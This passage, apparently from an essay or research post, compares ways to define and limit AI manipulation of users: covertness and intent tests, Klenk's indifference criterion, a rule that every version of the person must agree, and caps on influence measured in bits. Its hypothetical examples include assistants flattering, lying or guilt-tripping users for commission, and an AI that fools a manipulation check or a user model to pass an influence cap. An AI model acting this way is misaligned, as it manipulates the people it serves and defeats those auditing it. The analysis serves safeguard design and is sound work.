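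This seems a good answer for subjects where one can test understanding separately from agreement. It works less well for moral philosophy, where a teacher may think that a student who rejects the conclusion hasn't understood the argument. Another commenter observes that a sincere conspiracy theorist also wants people to understand, and can't tell that he isn't the helpful nerd. A rule about aims doesn't help if the AI is mistaken about the facts.

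### Forbidding covert or intended influence

A third approach forbids certain kinds of influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues sort definitions of manipulation by four features: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, intends to, does so covertly, and does harm. They define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change his behaviour, beliefs or preferences. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if he knows about it but doesn't accept it.

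Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives two examples of manipulation that isn't hidden. An estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, and the buyers know exactly why. A company makes cancelling a subscription so tiresome that customers give up, though they can see what it is doing. Covertness is also too broad a test, because many ordinary decisions depend on processes that people don't notice. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, victims could seemingly end it by spotting it, which would shift the burden from the manipulator to the victim.

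*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire. Covertness also has to be measured, and people who are asked whether a system tried to change their minds may say yes just because they were asked. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user can't see. It tests an interface that discloses manipulation during the conversation by measuring how far users' beliefs shift. Using the amount of influence to test a safeguard in this way may be better than limiting the amount itself.

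Intention is harder to observe. According to Carroll, Chan and colleagues, a system intends an effect if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will serve some objective. Drawing on work by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, they suggest testing for this by changing how people respond and seeing whether the system adapts to keep its influence. If Maya stopped responding to flattery and the assistant switched to guilt, that would suggest it was planning how to influence her.

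But a ban on intended influence would forbid the maths tutor too. It would also miss manipulation that nobody intends. Klenk describes software that tests versions of a web page and automatically keeps the one that sells most. That version may trick customers even though no person or program planned it. The ban might also miss planned influence that nobody can recognise. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that an AI's concepts might differ so much from people's that its planning doesn't look like planning to change anyone's mind, even if that is the result. This is close to Byrnes's worry, except that here the people lose track of what the AI is doing.

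Klenk proposes a criterion of *indifference*, under which influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and its method wasn't chosen to show people reasons. This criterion covers the cookies and the web page as well as the lie, and it doesn't require a machine to have intentions. To apply it, one could compare what a system said with what it would have said if it had aimed to show this user the relevant reasons. Klenk admits that the criterion may count every generative AI as manipulative, since such systems produce likely text whether or not it gives anyone reasons.

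A commenter on Byrnes's post proposes checking whether the outcome depends on what the listener is like, which is the same test as in Alex Turner's example of the red and blue shoes. An AI that wants everyone to choose pink ponies fails this test, because it will find an argument that works on each person. The test can give the wrong result when the facts are one-sided. Good advice would persuade nearly everyone not to lend money to a fraudster, and the commenter accepts that helpful advice should sometimes lead different people to the same answer.

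### Requiring every version of the person to agree

A designer could also leave the judgement to the person. The difficulty is which version of her to ask, since the assistant may create new ones. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if every version of the person that the AI could bring about rates it at least as highly as inaction:

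EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ

EU_θ(π) is the total reward that version θ expects from policy π. Inaction always passes. The *ParetoUD* rule picks a passing policy that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another.

The rule is meant to exclude policies like the one in the paper's opening example. Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant, trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothes her worries until she is happy to order fast food. Alice approves by the end, but her original self would be horrified, so the policy fails the rule. In the paper's example of Bob and the conspiracy content, the natural Bob objects to showing the content even to a Bob who already believes the theories, so only inaction passes.

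Carroll and colleagues call this conservatism the rule's main drawback. They respond that if nothing an AI could do would satisfy every future self the person might have, its designers should perhaps ask whether to build it at all. That is reasonable for a recommender that gains by radicalising people, but less so for a tutor.

Another problem is that this rule permits less as the AI becomes more persuasive. Suppose Maya now rates philosophy lessons 5 points above inaction and would rate them 8 above after taking them. The lessons pass. If the assistant then becomes able to turn her into someone who despises philosophy and would rate the lessons 1 point below inaction, they fail. They fail even if the assistant never uses this ability, because the rule counts every version of her that some policy could produce. A cap on bits, by contrast, permits more as AI becomes more capable. This rule's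 errors are safer, but it might forbid a highly persuasive AI from doing anything.

A weaker rule would require asking only the versions of Maya who actually exist. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. They point out that platforms have a conflict of interest. Consent in advance isn't conclusive either, since some people who agree to therapy later feel that the therapist manipulated them.

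Another commenter calls a change in a person's opinions *legitimate* if the person trusts the process that causes it. People usually trust their future opinions more than their present ones because they expect to learn something, but not if the change comes from getting drunk or being deceived. Similarly, most people avoid heroin even though they know they would want more of it after taking it. Byrnes thinks "legitimate" is a better word than "not manipulating", but he doesn't think it gives a precise definition, and he doesn't know how to build such a goal into the kind of AI he studies.

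### Whether a number is harder to reinterpret

A numerical limit on influence seems to avoid Byrnes's problem because KL divergence is defined without reference to free will. It also doesn't drift, as users' judgement can. Klenk imagines an AI that persuades its users that deceiving them or bypassing their reason is legitimate persuasion. The AI's behaviour would then no longer count as manipulation by its users' standards, but 0.029 bits would still be the same amount of influence.

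However, Maya's 50% depends on how much the observer knows. An AI that could predict her perfectly would put her chance of accepting at either 0% or 100%, both with the assistant's help and without it. The KL divergence is then zero if her choice is the same in both cases and infinite if it differs. Any finite cap would prohibit such an AI from changing a single decision, while allowing it to change everything about Maya that doesn't affect one. Temperature also depends on the observer's knowledge, since it is a useful idea for observers who can't track every particle, a point Byrnes borrows from Wentworth.

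The designer therefore has to say whose uncertainty counts. One option is a fixed model of Maya that the designer has tested. But a capable AI could find arguments whose effect the model underestimates, so that the model predicts a shift from 50% to 52% when Maya actually shifts to 90%. The AI could stay within the cap this way even if the definition of a bit were settled.

The same difficulty affects the choice of variables and baseline. If the cap covers only whether Maya takes the job, the assistant can still change how she feels about her parents. If it covers her values but not her beliefs, the assistant may classify a change as one of belief. Carroll and colleagues note that a designer has to decide what belongs to the person's state of mind and what belongs to the outside world. Farquhar and colleagues also had to choose a default for the delicate state, and they tried three different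 defaults.

A commenter on Byrnes's post uses the example of the AI that likes pink ponies to describe the general danger. Someone proposes telling the AI to report anything the commenter might consider manipulative. He replies that it could make sure nobody asks the awkward question, or that the honest answer sounds harmless. The AI would be looking for plans that lead to ponies and pass the test for manipulation, and he expects such plans to be manipulative by his present standards. The same would be true of an AI that looked for plans that lead to ponies and use less than 0.029 bits of influence.

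I think a numerical limit has an advantage only if someone other than the AI measures the influence. Byrnes's argument is about what an AI wants and which concepts it uses to plan. An auditor can compare the choices of randomly chosen groups with and without the assistant, and this comparison doesn't rely on the AI's concepts or its ability to predict each person. An outsider can't check an AI's understanding of "manipulation" by counting. The AI could still behave differently if it recognised the trial, and the auditor still has to choose which decisions to count.

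### A cap beside another rule

The rules fail in different cases, which is a reason to combine them. The table applies three of them to four things the assistant might do. The second rule removes the assistant's reason to act rather than blocking the act.

| What the assistant does | Maya's probability | Cap of 0.029 bits | No reward through her decision | Nothing covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a true warning about unpaid wages | 50% → 20% | prevents | permits | permits |
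| Lies to her to earn a commission | 50% → 45% | permits | prevents | prevents |
| Openly makes her feel guilty to earn a commission | 50% → 42% | permits | prevents | permits |
| Teaches her mostly cheerful facts because they are easiest to explain | 50% → 70% | prevents | permits | permits |

The rule about rewards handles the first three cases correctly. It misses the fourth, in which the assistant has no stake in Maya's decision but still pushes her towards moving, as the simulated recommenders did with their users. The cap catches this push, but it also catches the true warning. If exceeding the cap triggers a review instead of a block, the reviewer can let the warning stand and ask the developer to correct how the assistant chose facts in the fourth case. The cap adds little protection against small lies, so preventing them depends on the rule about rewards.

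A backstop also needs to work when the rule it supports fails. If the developer uses one model of Maya both to remove the reward and to compute the cap, an error in the model can disable both. If the model wrongly predicts that flattery doesn't affect her decision, the assistant may still be rewarded for flattery, and the resulting shift won't count toward the cap. The developer could use the model for training and leave the cap to an auditor who compares randomly chosen groups. The auditor would miss small shifts but would not repeat the model's mistakes.

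The reviewer still has to decide whether a large shift came from counsel or manipulation, and the transcript may not show which. Klenk's example is the sentence "you promised to give it to me!", which may be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation. The reviewer would need to find out why the assistant chose its words, for example by checking what it says to similar users when it has nothing to gain.
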